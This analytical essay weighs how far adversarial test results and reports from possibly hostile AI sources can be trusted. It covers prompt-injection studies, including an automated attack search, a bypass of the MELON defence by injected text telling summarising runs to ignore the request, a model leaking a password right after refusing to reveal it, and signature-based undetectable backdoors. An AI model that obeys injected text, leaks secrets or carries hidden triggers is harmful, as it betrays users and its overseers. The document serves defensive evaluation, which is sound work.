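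A test result depends on the setting as well as the model. VentureBeat reports that an attack that usually got through to Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface failed in all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. Citing the system card for the newer Opus 4.8, it also reports that three months later an adaptive attacker got through to that model on 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, or 2.09% with safeguards. The attacks may have differed, so the newer model wasn't necessarily worse, but a zero success rate in one test guarantees little about the next.

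The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. The 3/*n* rule would support a failure rate below about 2.3% if the scenarios were a random sample of what the agent will meet, but attacks are not a random sample.

A model's failure rate also depends on the attacker. OpenAI trains an AI attacker, GPT-Red, by rewarding it whenever it makes another model fail. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which are typed straight into the conversation. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 15 independent attempts succeeds would be under 1%, compared with 20.0% in Gray Swan's test of injections hidden in outside material. The two tests measure different things, so one figure doesn't refute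 the other. OpenAI had also trained its models on GPT-Red's attacks, so the low failure rate is weak evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar attacker.

### Random errors and malicious errors

Learning theory compares random errors with errors that someone chooses, and this comparison shows precisely when a defender can outweigh hostile data by collecting more data.

Suppose a developer wants to build a scanner by showing a learning program packages labelled "safe" or "malicious". The program has to find a rule that is wrong on at most a share *e* of future packages. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning from Noisy Examples*, studied what happens when each label has the same independent chance *η* of being the wrong way round. The correct rule then disagrees with a share *η* of the labels. A rule that is wrong on a share *e* of packages disagrees with

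$$(1-e)\,\eta + e\,(1-\eta) = \eta + e\,(1-2\eta)$$

of them. The first term counts packages that the rule gets right but whose labels flipped, and the second counts those it gets wrong and whose labels didn't. The difference between the two rules is *e*(1 − 2*η*), which is positive whenever *η* is below one half. With *e* at 5% and as many as 40% of labels wrong, the correct rule disagrees with 40% of the labels and the bad rule with 41%. It takes many examples to see a gap of one percentage point, but with enough of them the correct rule wins. Random noise below one half makes learning slower, but not impossible.

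Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, let an adversary replace a share of the examples with whatever it likes. They proved that no method can guarantee an error below *e* if that share reaches

$$\frac{e}{1+e}$$

which is about 4.8% when *e* is 5%.

To see why, suppose a program learns to classify software packages from 2,100 examples, of which the adversary wrote 100 (4.8%). Of the 2,000 genuine examples, 5%, or 100, are packages that contact an outside server during installation, and all of these are malicious. The adversary uses all 100 of its examples to add packages of this kind labelled "safe". The data now contains 100 such packages labelled "malicious" and 100 labelled "safe". It would be identical if these packages were really safe and the adversary had labelled its own copies "malicious". Whatever rule the program learns for these packages could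 therefore be wrong, and they make up 5% of the packages it will later classify. Collecting ten times as much data wouldn't help if the adversary still wrote the same share, because the labels would be split 1,000 to 1,000.

If the same 4.8% of labels had flipped at random, only about 5 of the 105 packages of this kind would have the wrong label, and the program would easily learn the right rule. The adversary does more harm because it concentrates its errors on the one question where they can produce a tie, rather than spreading them over all the cases.

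The share of fraudulent examples that a developer can tolerate shrinks as the target error does. For a target error of 0.1%, it is just under 0.1%. The theorem describes the worst case, in which the learner has only the examples. A few hundred packages that the developer inspected personally could help it choose between rules that fit the examples equally well. But a company that judges software by public ratings, or trains a scanner on samples that strangers submit, can't assume that more data will make a small amount of fraud harmless.

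### Twelve defences that had passed their own tests

A defence against prompt injection can do well in its original tests and still usually fail against attacks designed to beat it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences. Some were defences against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get prohibited content out of a model, and the rest were against prompt injection. Most of the original tests had reported attack success rates near zero, using either a fixed list of known attacks or automated methods that took no account of the defence. Nasr and colleagues designed attacks for each defence and broke most of them more than 90% of the time.

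For the agents, their main method was an automated search. A language model proposes eight versions of an injected text, the researchers' program runs them against the defended agent, and a second model scores each from 1 to 10 for how close it came. The program keeps the promising versions and feeds them back to the first model with a record of what happened. The search stops after 800 queries. On a set of 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a standard test of agents that use tools, success rates for two of the models were:

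| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI filter | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard filter | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard filter | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor filter | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
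| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

Spotlighting uses delimiters to show the model which text to attend to, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The filters are separate models that look for injections.

With GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack failed in all 80 scenarios, with or without a defence. If those scenarios had been a random sample of future attacks, the 3/*n* rule would have put the rate of successful attacks below 4%. But the search found a successful attack in 47% to 81% of the scenarios. The fixed attack's results were also useless for comparing defences, since they were the same for every defence.

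Attackers can adapt to a defence such as MELON, which runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's task with a request to summarise the material. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the material rather than the user, so MELON flags it. Once the attacker's model had details of how MELON worked, it quickly found a way around it. The injected text requested the harmful action but included an instruction for any system that was only summarising to ignore the request. The second run then no longer made the harmful call, and the attack's success rate on the Llama 3.3 model rose from 76% to 95%.

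People did even better than the search. In a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, at least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the search had also tried, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. Individual submissions often had little chance of working. Only 0.2% worked against GPT-5 Mini with prompt sandwiching, but 500 independent submissions at that rate would have a 63% chance of including at least one success.

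Nasr and colleagues don't offer their figures as a ranking of defences, because they used several benchmarks and chose the attack they expected to work best against each defence. They also left out designs that fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside text, because attacks on those designs were bound to fail in most of the study's scenarios.

### Attackers that learn from refusals

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured how much of an attacker's success comes from learning. They wrote 21 scenarios in which a defending model has a task, such as scoring suppliers or answering support tickets, and an attacking model controls part of what it reads. After each attempt, the attacker sees the defender's reply and whether the attack worked, and can try again up to 15 times. The defender starts each attempt with no memory of earlier ones, like an agent that opens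 a new session for every request.

Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, with five contests per scenario for every pairing, 945 in all. In the first round alone, attackers succeeded in 0% to 1% of contests. Over 15 rounds, they succeeded in 8.3% to 19.0%, depending on the defender, according to the abstract Jain and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML. The full paper reports slightly lower rates for the same number of contests: 7.9% against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini. The rates were still rising when the contests ended.

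To isolate the effect of learning, the researchers ran three scenarios with and without the attacker's memory. Attackers that could see their past attempts won 13 of 36 contests. Attackers without memory won none, although they also had 15 attempts per contest, for a total of up to 540 consecutive failures. If those failures were independent tests, the 3/*n* rule would give an upper bound on the success rate of about 0.6% per attempt, or 8% over 15 attempts, but attackers with memory won 36% of their contests.

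The averages also hid serious weaknesses. In one scenario the defender had to protect a password, and attackers got it from Opus in 9 of 15 contests (60%) but from GPT-5.4 and Gemini in only 1 of 15 each. In one contest, Opus refused to reveal the password and then included it in an explanation of how to format a database connection. Gemini had a different weakness. In a larger follow-up with 60 contests per model, it accepted a forged change to a reviewer's score 47 times, while GPT-5.4 did so once and Opus never did. An attacker who knows which model an agent uses will choose a scenario where that model is weak, so the 60% is more informative than the 7.9% for anyone who plans to give Opus a password.

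Most of these cells are small, and the 95% interval for the 60% figure is 36% to 80%. The larger runs confirmed both weaknesses, but the researchers picked those scenarios because their first results stood out. None of the defenders could use real tools, and the attacking models sometimes refused to attack, which a determined person would not do.

There is also no fixed multiplier for converting an attack's first-attempt success rate into its rate over repeated attempts. Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 models with single messages and with longer conversations. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that in longer conversations the success rate rose from 2.7% to 24.7% against GPT-5.4 but fell from 64.9% to 30.9% against Amazon's Nova Micro. The models would be ranked differently on single messages than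 on conversations.

### Backdoors that testing can't find

In all these experiments the opponent was outside the system. Testing can reveal even less if the opponent built the system. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves that someone who trains a classifier can plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off) that no feasible amount of testing will find.

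Their most general construction uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message but anyone with the matching public key can check. The builder adds a step to an ordinary classifier that checks whether one part of the input is a valid signature on the rest. If it is, the modified classifier outputs whatever answer the builder chose. Otherwise, it returns the original classifier's output. In the package example, the scanner's makers could hide a signature in a package as a random-looking string in a comment, and their scanner would label the package "safe" whatever else was in it.

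A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to see any difference between this scanner and an honest one. If the signature scheme is secure, the chance of doing so is negligible, even for a tester who submits millions of packages and chooses each one based on earlier verdicts. Both scanners would therefore pass the 300-package test equally often, so a pass should not change how strongly the company suspects a backdoor.

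The proof assumes that secure signatures exist, which cryptographers generally believe but nobody has proved. It also assumes that the tester has limited computing power and sees only inputs and outputs, since someone who could read the scanner's code might notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe backdoors that stay hidden from a tester who can inspect the whole trained model and its training data. They prove this only for particular kinds of simple model, not for large language models, and under further assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard. The builder also has to get the trigger into the input, which is easy if the builder or an accomplice writes the package.

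The theorem shows what a dishonest builder could do, but it isn't evidence that any particular builder has done it. By testing the scanner, the company can still learn how well it handles packages without a trigger. To be confident that there is no backdoor, the company needs other evidence, such as how the system was built. Alternatively, it can use defences that don't depend on detecting attacks, so that a wrong verdict does less damage.

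### Do adaptive tests exaggerate the danger?

A developer could object that the attackers in these experiments had advantages that real ones lack. Nasr and colleagues assumed large computing resources and gave their search the filters' confidence scores. Contest participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. An attacker who plants an injection on a web page usually doesn't find out how an agent reacted, and can't try 800 versions on the same agent without anyone noticing.

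Successful searches took fewer queries than the limit suggests, with a median of 13 to 110 to the first success, depending on the model and the defence. Keeping the defence secret didn't help much. The search beat MELON on Llama 3.3 in 76% of scenarios before it had any information about how MELON worked, and the contest participants didn't know which defences they faced, if any.

Attackers can also practise in private if they can get a copy of the system. When Jain and colleagues replayed recordings of successful attacks, the attacks worked again in 67.2% of trials on the same model, but in only 11.8% on a different model. Someone who can rent the same model or buy the same filter therefore gets most of the benefit of repeated attempts without sending the real target anything suspicious.

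Still, the objection is right about some systems. When the defending models in *Adaptive Adversaries* could remember earlier rounds, the attackers' success rate fell from 57.4% to 31.5%. A defender that recognises repeated attempts, limits how many it accepts, or keeps its verdicts private denies the attacker some of what it needs. A test under those restrictions is fair as long as the defender can enforce them. In the package example, the scanner's makers would have to stop package authors from getting verdicts on their own files. Nasr and colleagues also think filters are useful against unsophisticated attacks, which may be most of what an ordinary agent faces.

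A high adaptive success rate shows that an attack exists and roughly how hard it is to find, but not how often anyone will look for it. A low rate shows only that these attackers failed with this much effort. People outperformed the automated search in the 2025 contest, but Help Net Security reports that GPT-Red later succeeded on 84% of a set of scenarios against GPT-5.1, while human testers succeeded on a small share of them. A defence tested only by the humans would have looked far safer than it was.

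### What a test report must state

To support reliance on a system that may face an opponent, a test report has to let readers judge whether their own opponents would be weaker than the ones in the test. That takes more than one percentage:

- The exact system, including its version, settings and safeguards. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes how turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast roughly halved the success of attacks over several turns, from 88%.
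- What the attackers knew, what feedback they received, how many attempts they had, and whether they could practise beforehand. If the attacks came from a fixed list, the report should say how old the list is and whether the developer trained on it.
- Success rates by number of attempts and for each scenario, including the worst one. Cisco also recommends separate rates for each attack strategy.
- The number of distinct attacks and scenarios, with margins of error. Readers can't apply the 3/*n* rule if they don't know whether 10,000 attempts were 10,000 ideas or 10.
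- The spread between repeated runs. Abdelnabi and colleagues point out that an agent can behave securely in one run and insecurely in the next, which an average conceals.
- How the testers decided what counted as a success. Nasr and colleagues checked their successes by hand because models that grade results automatically can be fooled too.
- How well the system still does its ordinary work. With PIGuard, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, down from 74% without it.

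The claim that the scanner "catches 99% of malicious packages" would meet almost none of these requirements. A more useful report would state, for example, that 20 experienced programmers each had a week and 100 submissions to get a malicious package past the current version, that they could see every verdict, and how many succeeded. Even then, the company would have to trust that the scanner's makers had run the test and reported it honestly.

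## What a possibly hostile source's word is worth

A "safe" verdict from a scanner that may be hostile is weak evidence, much like a suspect's denial, because guilty suspects deny things too. How much the coding agent can learn from the verdict depends on how often the scanner would call a malicious package safe, and a hostile scanner would do so every time.

The likelihood ratio measures this. It is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on the claim by this ratio to get the new odds. In the package example, 1 in 100 packages is malicious, so the odds that a package is safe start at 99 to 1.

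### The scanner's "safe" as evidence

Let *q* be the probability that the scanner is hostile, and suppose a hostile scanner always says "safe". Suppose also, for now, that *q* is the same for safe and malicious packages. With probability 1 − *q* the scanner is honest, and it then gives the label "safe" to 95% of safe packages and 1% of malicious ones. The likelihood ratio of "safe" is therefore

$$L(q)=\frac{(1-q)\,0.95+q}{(1-q)\,0.01+q}$$

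| Chance that the scanner is hostile | Likelihood ratio of "safe" | Chance that the package is malicious after "safe" | Ratio if the honest scanner were flawless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95 | 0.011% | no limit |
| 1% | 48 | 0.021% | 100 |
| 5% | 16 | 0.063% | 20 |
| 20% | 4.6 | 0.22% | 5 |
| 100% | 1 | 1% | 1 |

A 1% chance that a scanner is hostile is enough to halve the value of its "safe" verdict. Suppose that 10,000 of a million packages are malicious. If every scanner is honest, 100 of the malicious packages pass. If 5% of scanners are hostile, they receive 500 of the malicious packages and pass them all, while the honest scanners pass 95 of the other 9,500. That makes 595 malicious packages labeled "safe", 84% of them by hostile scanners.

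A more accurate scanner would help only a little. If an honest scanner never made a mistake, it would pass every safe package and no malicious one. The top of the fraction would then be 1 and the bottom would be *q*, so the ratio can never exceed 1/*q*. At a 5% chance of hostility, making the scanner perfectly accurate raises the ratio from 16 to 20, while cutting the chance of hostility to 1% raises it to 48 without any improvement in accuracy.

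Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, analyse the same structure in economics. A country's leader wants a firm to invest and commissions a report on the economy from the central bank. With some probability, the bank gives in to pressure and publishes whatever the leader wants. If the bank gives in one time in three, a favourable report raises the firm's confidence that the economy is good from 50% to only 75%, even if the report was designed to be perfectly accurate. That is a likelihood ratio of 3, or 1/*q*.

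The same limit applies to a long report with arguments and technical detail if a hostile source could have written what an honest one would write about a safe package. Extra detail raises the ratio only if a hostile source would have trouble producing it or the agent can check it.

The verdict "unsafe" is as informative as it would be from a scanner known to be honest, because a hostile scanner never gives it in this example. Whatever *q* is, the verdict is 19.8 times as likely for a malicious package as for a safe one, so it would raise the chance that the package is malicious from 1% to about 17%. This depends on knowing which verdict a hostile source would favor. A scanner run by the package's competitor might return "unsafe" for everything.

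### When hostility depends on the truth

So far the chance of meeting a hostile scanner has been the same for every package. Now suppose that half of all malicious packages come with a scanner that their author has captured, and that no safe packages do. Safe packages still get the label "safe" 95% of the time. Malicious ones get it 50.5% of the time, since the captured scanners pass all of their half and the honest ones pass 1% of theirs. The likelihood ratio is

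$$\frac{0.95}{0.5+0.5\times 0.01}\approx 1.9$$

and the verdict lowers the chance that the package is malicious only from 1% to 0.53%.

In this case, hostile scanners accompany half of the malicious packages, or 1 in 200 of all packages. If the same 0.5% of scanners were hostile regardless of the package, the likelihood ratio would be about 64 and the remaining risk 0.016%. A random audit of scanners would find the same number of hostile ones in both cases, although the verdict is over thirty times stronger as evidence in the second.

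The second case is more realistic because capturing a scanner takes effort, and someone with a safe package gains nothing by it. Somebody who has broken into a scanner will use it for the package they want installed. Authors who can choose which scanner's verdict to show have the same incentive to look for a corrupt one. An author can also have the same effect on the ratio without capturing a scanner, by privately resubmitting altered versions until one passes.

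The company therefore needs to estimate the probability that an attacker could have obtained this verdict for a malicious package. The scanner's record on ordinary packages is little help in estimating this, and for a capable attacker the probability could be close to 1.

### Free and costly messages

The calculation was based on the assumption that a hostile scanner always reports "safe". Game theorists instead derive what a source will say from its goals, by looking for an equilibrium. In an equilibrium, the source says whatever serves it best given how the listener will respond, and the listener responds in the best way given what the source would say in each situation.

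*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) founded the study of cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send and that nobody can verify. Suppose a seller's agent knows a product's quality on a scale from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and wants the buyer's estimate to be 10 points too high. If the buyer believed exact figures, the agent would inflate them. But two vague messages can work: "low" if the quality is below 30 and "high" if it is above. The buyer then estimates 15 or 65, the midpoints of the two ranges. If the quality is exactly 30, the agent wants an estimate of 40, which is 25 points from either, so it has no reason to prefer one message. Below 30 it does better with "low", and above 30 it does better with "high".

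The seller has no reason to lie when its messages are this vague, because the only available exaggeration is too big to be useful. Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibrium messages are always vague in this way, revealing only which interval the truth lies in. The further the two sides' interests diverge, the less the source can convey. With a bias of 2 points, the seller could credibly distinguish five levels of quality, but with a bias of 25 or more it could convey nothing.

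Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course that talk carries no information if the source always wants the same action. If "safe" made installation more likely, a hostile scanner that wanted every package installed would say "safe" every time, and the agent would learn nothing from it.

A biased source can still be informative about questions in which it has no stake. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who wants to sell one of them but doesn't care which. The seller can credibly say which is better, and in Wolitzky's example this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and leaves the buyer better off. Similarly, if a software vendor earns the same from two products, an agent could rely on it to say which one suits a task, while ignoring its opinion on whether to buy either.

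Costly signals can help if they cost a dishonest source more than an honest one. Suppose a package's author can post a $10,000 bond, which is forfeited if anyone finds malicious code. A malicious author has a 90% chance of losing the bond, while an honest author has a 1% chance of losing it through somebody's mistake. Posting the bond therefore costs a malicious author $9,000 on average and an honest author $100. If having the package accepted is worth $2,000 to each, only the honest author will post the bond. But if the malicious author expects to make $50,000 by getting into many companies at once, both will post it, and the bond will no longer help users tell them apart.

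Much of what people treat as evidence of good faith, such as careful documentation or months of patient help with a project, worked because faking it took about as much labour as doing it honestly, and few attackers thought it worthwhile. A capable AI system reduces the labour of both the faked and the honest work. A bond still costs an attacker money however capable its AI system is, provided that somebody detects the malicious code and can collect the bond.

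### Claims that the listener can verify

The results change if sources can withhold information but can't lie. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with a closed box that could hold up to 100 apples. The seller may state a minimum, which the buyer can later check at no cost. If the seller states "at least six", the buyer should conclude that the box holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have stated "at least seven". If the seller states no minimum, the buyer should assume the box is empty. Sellers who expect buyers to reason like this disclose everything, starting with those who have the most apples and continuing down to those with the fewest. Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom reached the same result independently and later reviewed it in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*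 (2008).

This suggests that the coding agent should treat missing evidence as grounds for suspicion. If an author could easily let outsiders rebuild the package from its published source code and doesn't, the agent should ask why. But missing evidence is suspicious only if the author has it and could easily show it, and an honest volunteer may never have heard of such a check.

People are bad at inferring that a source who stays silent is withholding bad news. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015), 324 people played a game in which a sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and either revealed it or said nothing. Senders earned more if the receiver guessed high, and receivers earned more if they guessed accurately. About 95% of senders with a 4 or a 5 revealed it. In theory, senders with a 2 should also have revealed it, but most stayed silent and earned more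 as a result, because receivers guessed too high when they heard nothing. Many participants who exploited this mistake as senders still made it as receivers.

Playing 45 rounds didn't correct this by itself. Participants behaved as theory predicts only when they learned the true number after every round. General statistics about how often senders disclosed, given late in the session, weren't enough. An agent that installs packages rarely gets such feedback, since it may never find out what a package's author chose not to disclose. Jin and colleagues also mention theoretical work on sellers who avoid testing their own products so that nobody can later ask for the results.

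A source can also benefit from choosing what to investigate, even if it has to publish whatever it finds. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), a prosecutor faces a judge who convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The judge would acquit everyone if there were no investigation, and would convict only the 30 guilty defendants if the investigation were perfect. The prosecutor designs an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A defendant with an incriminating result is then exactly as likely to be guilty as innocent, so the judge convicts 60 of the 100.

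The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and reasons correctly, but the investigation doesn't make her verdicts more accurate. She is right about the 30 guilty defendants and the 40 innocent ones she acquits, and she would also have been right 70 times if she had acquitted everyone. A scanner company that earned a fee for every installation could do what the prosecutor did, without misreporting any result, by choosing tests just strict enough for customers to act on "safe".

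Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor can't distort or conceal the outcome. Lipnowski and colleagues relax this assumption. In their example, a leader with a fully independent central bank commissions a vague report that leaves the firm no better off. When the bank gives in to the leader one time in three, a vague report no longer convinces the firm, so the leader has to commission a fully accurate one, and the firm's expected profit rises from 1/4 to 1/3. If the bank were any weaker, no report could persuade the firm to make the large investment. Some suspicion can therefore benefit a listener because it forces the source to provide better evidence.

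### Misleading with true statements

An author can also mislead by running many tests and publishing the favourable ones. Suppose independent tests exist that a safe package passes 90% of the time and a malicious one 30% of the time. The author publishes three genuine results, all passes. What they are worth depends on the rule by which the author selected them:

| What the author did | Likelihood ratio in favour of "safe" |
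|---|---|
| Ran three tests and published all the results | 27 |
| Ran ten tests and published three passes, having decided to publish nothing if there were fewer | 1.6 |
| Ran ten tests and published every pass | about 1/30,000 |

The first figure is 3 × 3 × 3, since each pass is three times as likely for a safe package. The second is low because a malicious package has a 62% chance of passing at least three of ten tests. In the third case, publishing only three passes means the package failed the other seven tests, which would be extremely unlikely for a safe package. The same three true statements can therefore be good evidence that the package is safe, almost no evidence, or overwhelming evidence that it is malicious.

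An agent that knows the selection rule can correct for it by asking how likely the source would have been to present exactly this evidence if the claim were false. If the agent doesn't know the rule or the number of tests, it can't calculate a likelihood ratio, and it is safer to assume that the author ran as many tests as it could. Automation makes it easy to run 30 tests, and a malicious package would pass at least three of them 99.8% of the time, so three published passes would be almost no evidence that the package is safe. Requiring the author to announce the tests in advance and publish every result would make the passes informative again, if somebody other than the author could enforce the requirement.

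Selection can also be subtler than picking test results. An AI system that summarises a debate for an agent might quote every side accurately, but choose the strongest passages from one side and the clumsiest from the others. Checking the quotations would not reveal this. The agent would have to read some of what the summary left out, or know what the summariser stood to gain.

### Assumptions that a capable AI source can break

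These models describe the incentives of an interested source, but each requires the listener to know things that may be hard to learn about an AI system. In the seller example, the buyer can interpret "high" only because it knows the bias is 10 points. An agent often doesn't know who operates the system it is talking to, what the operator wants, or whether a third party has taken over the system.

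How freely the source can lie is also unknown. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk, where nothing deters lying, to verifiable disclosure, where lying is impossible. A well-known firm that could be sued for lying falls in between. An anonymous system is close to the cheap-talk end and may be able to make its claims look verified, as the forged record of a code review did.

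The theory also assumes that listeners reason perfectly, but an attacker who can practise on a copy of the agent's model only needs an argument that this model accepts, even if it is a bad one. *Long Cheap Talk* (Aumann and Hart, 2003) proves that long conversations can achieve more than a single message even between perfectly rational parties, so an analysis of one verdict doesn't show what a source could achieve over a hundred exchanges.

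Finally, all these models assume that a message can affect the listener only by changing its beliefs. If a prompt injection in the scanner's report can directly make the agent install the package, the likelihood ratio of the word "safe" doesn't matter.

### Is there a default right to believe?

Philosophers disagree about whether a listener needs any evidence about a source before believing it. Thomas Reid, in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), held that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe others. Tyler Burge, in "Content Preservation" (1993), argues that a listener is entitled to accept an intelligible message presented as true unless stronger reasons count against it. David Hume, by contrast, argued in "Of Miracles" (1748) that testimony deserves belief only because experience has shown that reports usually match the facts. Elizabeth Fricker, in "Against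 Gullibility" (1994), adds that listeners should assess each speaker for signs of dishonesty or incompetence.

The best argument for a default right to believe testimony is that nobody could manage without one. C. A. J. Coady's *Testimony* (1992) argues against Hume that no individual has checked more than a tiny fraction of the reports they rely on, and that most of the information they could check those reports against also came from other people. The coding agent has the same problem, because if the company asks an auditor whether the scanner is honest, the auditor's answer is also testimony. Critics reply that a right to believe without evidence would license gullibility, and that adults constantly judge speakers' motives and competence, even if they don't notice.

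When deception is likely, the two sides give much the same advice. Reid thought that children believe everything they are told until they encounter deceit, and that experience then makes them more cautious. Burge holds that we may accept what we are told by default, but not when we have contrary reasons. Hume counted a witness's interest in the matter as a ground for doubt. If the company knew that the scanner's owner had a stake in the package, none of the three philosophers would tell it to accept a "safe" result without other evidence.

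They still disagree about a source that could be hostile but shows no sign of it. Defenders of a default right to believe a source usually say that the general possibility of error isn't a reason to withhold belief. The effect on the likelihood ratio is a reason not to rely on this principle when an opponent may be involved. A 5% chance of hostility reduces the ratio from 95 to 16 even if this scanner looks impeccable, and a competent attacker will make sure it does. Burge's case for the default is also weaker for AI systems. He treats an intelligible message as a sign of a rational source, and a rational source as a guide to truth unless there is evidence to the contrary, but a language model can produce intelligible text for whatever purpose its operator has.

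A capable adversary causes trouble for the other side too. Hume's listener relies on a record of accurate reports, which a hostile source can build by telling the truth until a lie becomes worthwhile. Fricker's listener watches for signs of dishonesty, which works only if there are signs and the listener can recognise them. A default right to believe may be reasonable for an agent that looks up opening hours, because hostility is rare there and a mistake does little harm. For the package, the company needs a positive reason to think *q* is small, because without one it can't tell how high the limit of 1/*q* is.

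### How persuasive AI systems are

In June 2026, researchers at AISI, the University of Oxford and elsewhere first posted *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which tested how well people resist AI persuasion. It analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people in four studies. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on one of ten UK policy issues before and after a conversation that lasted a median of 14 minutes. They talked to either one of several AI models or a human persuader, and nobody told them which. A control group talked to an AI about something neutral.

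The AI models moved attitudes by an average of 13.9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with the control group. Elite debaters, including competitors from world championships, moved them 6.0 points less than AI did, although the debaters could prepare in advance and compete for £1,000 bonuses. Professional canvassers moved them 5.9 points less than AI did. In the fourth study, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations by an average of 21.3 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity raised them by 6.6 pence.

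Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the volume of information. The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers restricted the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

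Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether people felt a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of its claims that were inaccurate. This suggests that a hostile source may be hard to detect by its manner. But the researchers had instructed the models to persuade with information and not to deceive, so the study doesn't measure how well a system could hide a deliberate lie.

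The researchers contacted participants from the first three studies again five to ten months later. Among those who answered, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new decision about donating. But this fading offers little protection when a decision takes only a moment, as when a user approves an installation because an agent has relayed a convincing explanation.

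The listeners were paid volunteers discussing politics and charity, so these figures don't estimate how often an AI listener would accept a false claim. An AI agent can read 294 words as easily as 54 and may be able to look up all 37 claims, which removes part of the advantage that AI had over people. The agent may also have weaknesses that people lack. The overreliance experiments are more direct evidence about AI listeners, which often adopted false content even when nothing tried to persuade them.

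If an agent receives 37 claims from one source and can check none of them, a hostile source could have supplied all 37, so together they are worth no more than 1/*q*. An agent that grows steadily more confident as such claims accumulate is making the same mistake the human listeners seem to have made.

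## How much assurance a decision needs

An agent can sensibly rely on an input that might be harmful, provided the chance of harm is small enough for what it stands to gain and lose. Let *B* be the benefit if the input is sound and *L* the loss if it is harmful, both compared with declining the input, and let *p* be the probability of harm. Relying is better than declining on average if (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than *pL*, or

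$$p < \frac{B}{B+L}$$

If installing the package would bring a benefit of $20 if it is safe and cost $20,000 if it is malicious, the coding agent should install it only when the chance that it is malicious is below 20/20,020, or about 0.1%.

Medicine has a rule of the same form. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes Pauker and Kassirer's model for a doctor who can order no further tests. The doctor treats if the probability of disease is above the harm of treating a healthy patient divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of treating a sick one. In the package example, the agent "treats" by writing the code itself, which wastes $20 of work if the package is safe and saves $20,000 if it isn't, so the threshold is again about 0.1%. *Rational decision making in medicine* explains that such a threshold links evidence, which comes in degrees,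 to a yes-or-no decision.

### Whether the scanner's verdict is enough

Before any scan, the package has a 1% chance of being malicious, ten times the acceptable risk, and installing it would lose the company $180 on average. Evidence would have to raise the odds that the package is safe from 99:1 to more than 1,000:1, which requires a likelihood ratio above 10.1. A "safe" verdict from a scanner known to be honest has a likelihood ratio of 95, and installing on that basis gains the company about $18 on average.

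If the scanner has a chance *q* of being hostile, and a hostile scanner always says "safe", the verdict is good enough only if

$$\frac{0.95(1-q)+q}{0.01(1-q)+q} > 10.1, \quad\text{which means}\quad q < 8.5\%$$

At a 5% chance of hostility, installation gains about $7 on average. At 20% it loses $24, and making the scanner more accurate when it is honest couldn't change the decision, since the limit of 1/*q* is then 5. Even perfect accuracy would only raise the tolerable chance of hostility from 8.5% to 9.9%. A company that sees a 20% chance that its scanner is hostile should therefore find out who controls it, or look for evidence that doesn't depend on it.

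This calculation assumes hostile scanners are equally common among safe and malicious packages. If only malicious authors capture scanners, the limit is still about 8.5%, but it applies to the share of malicious packages that have a captured scanner.

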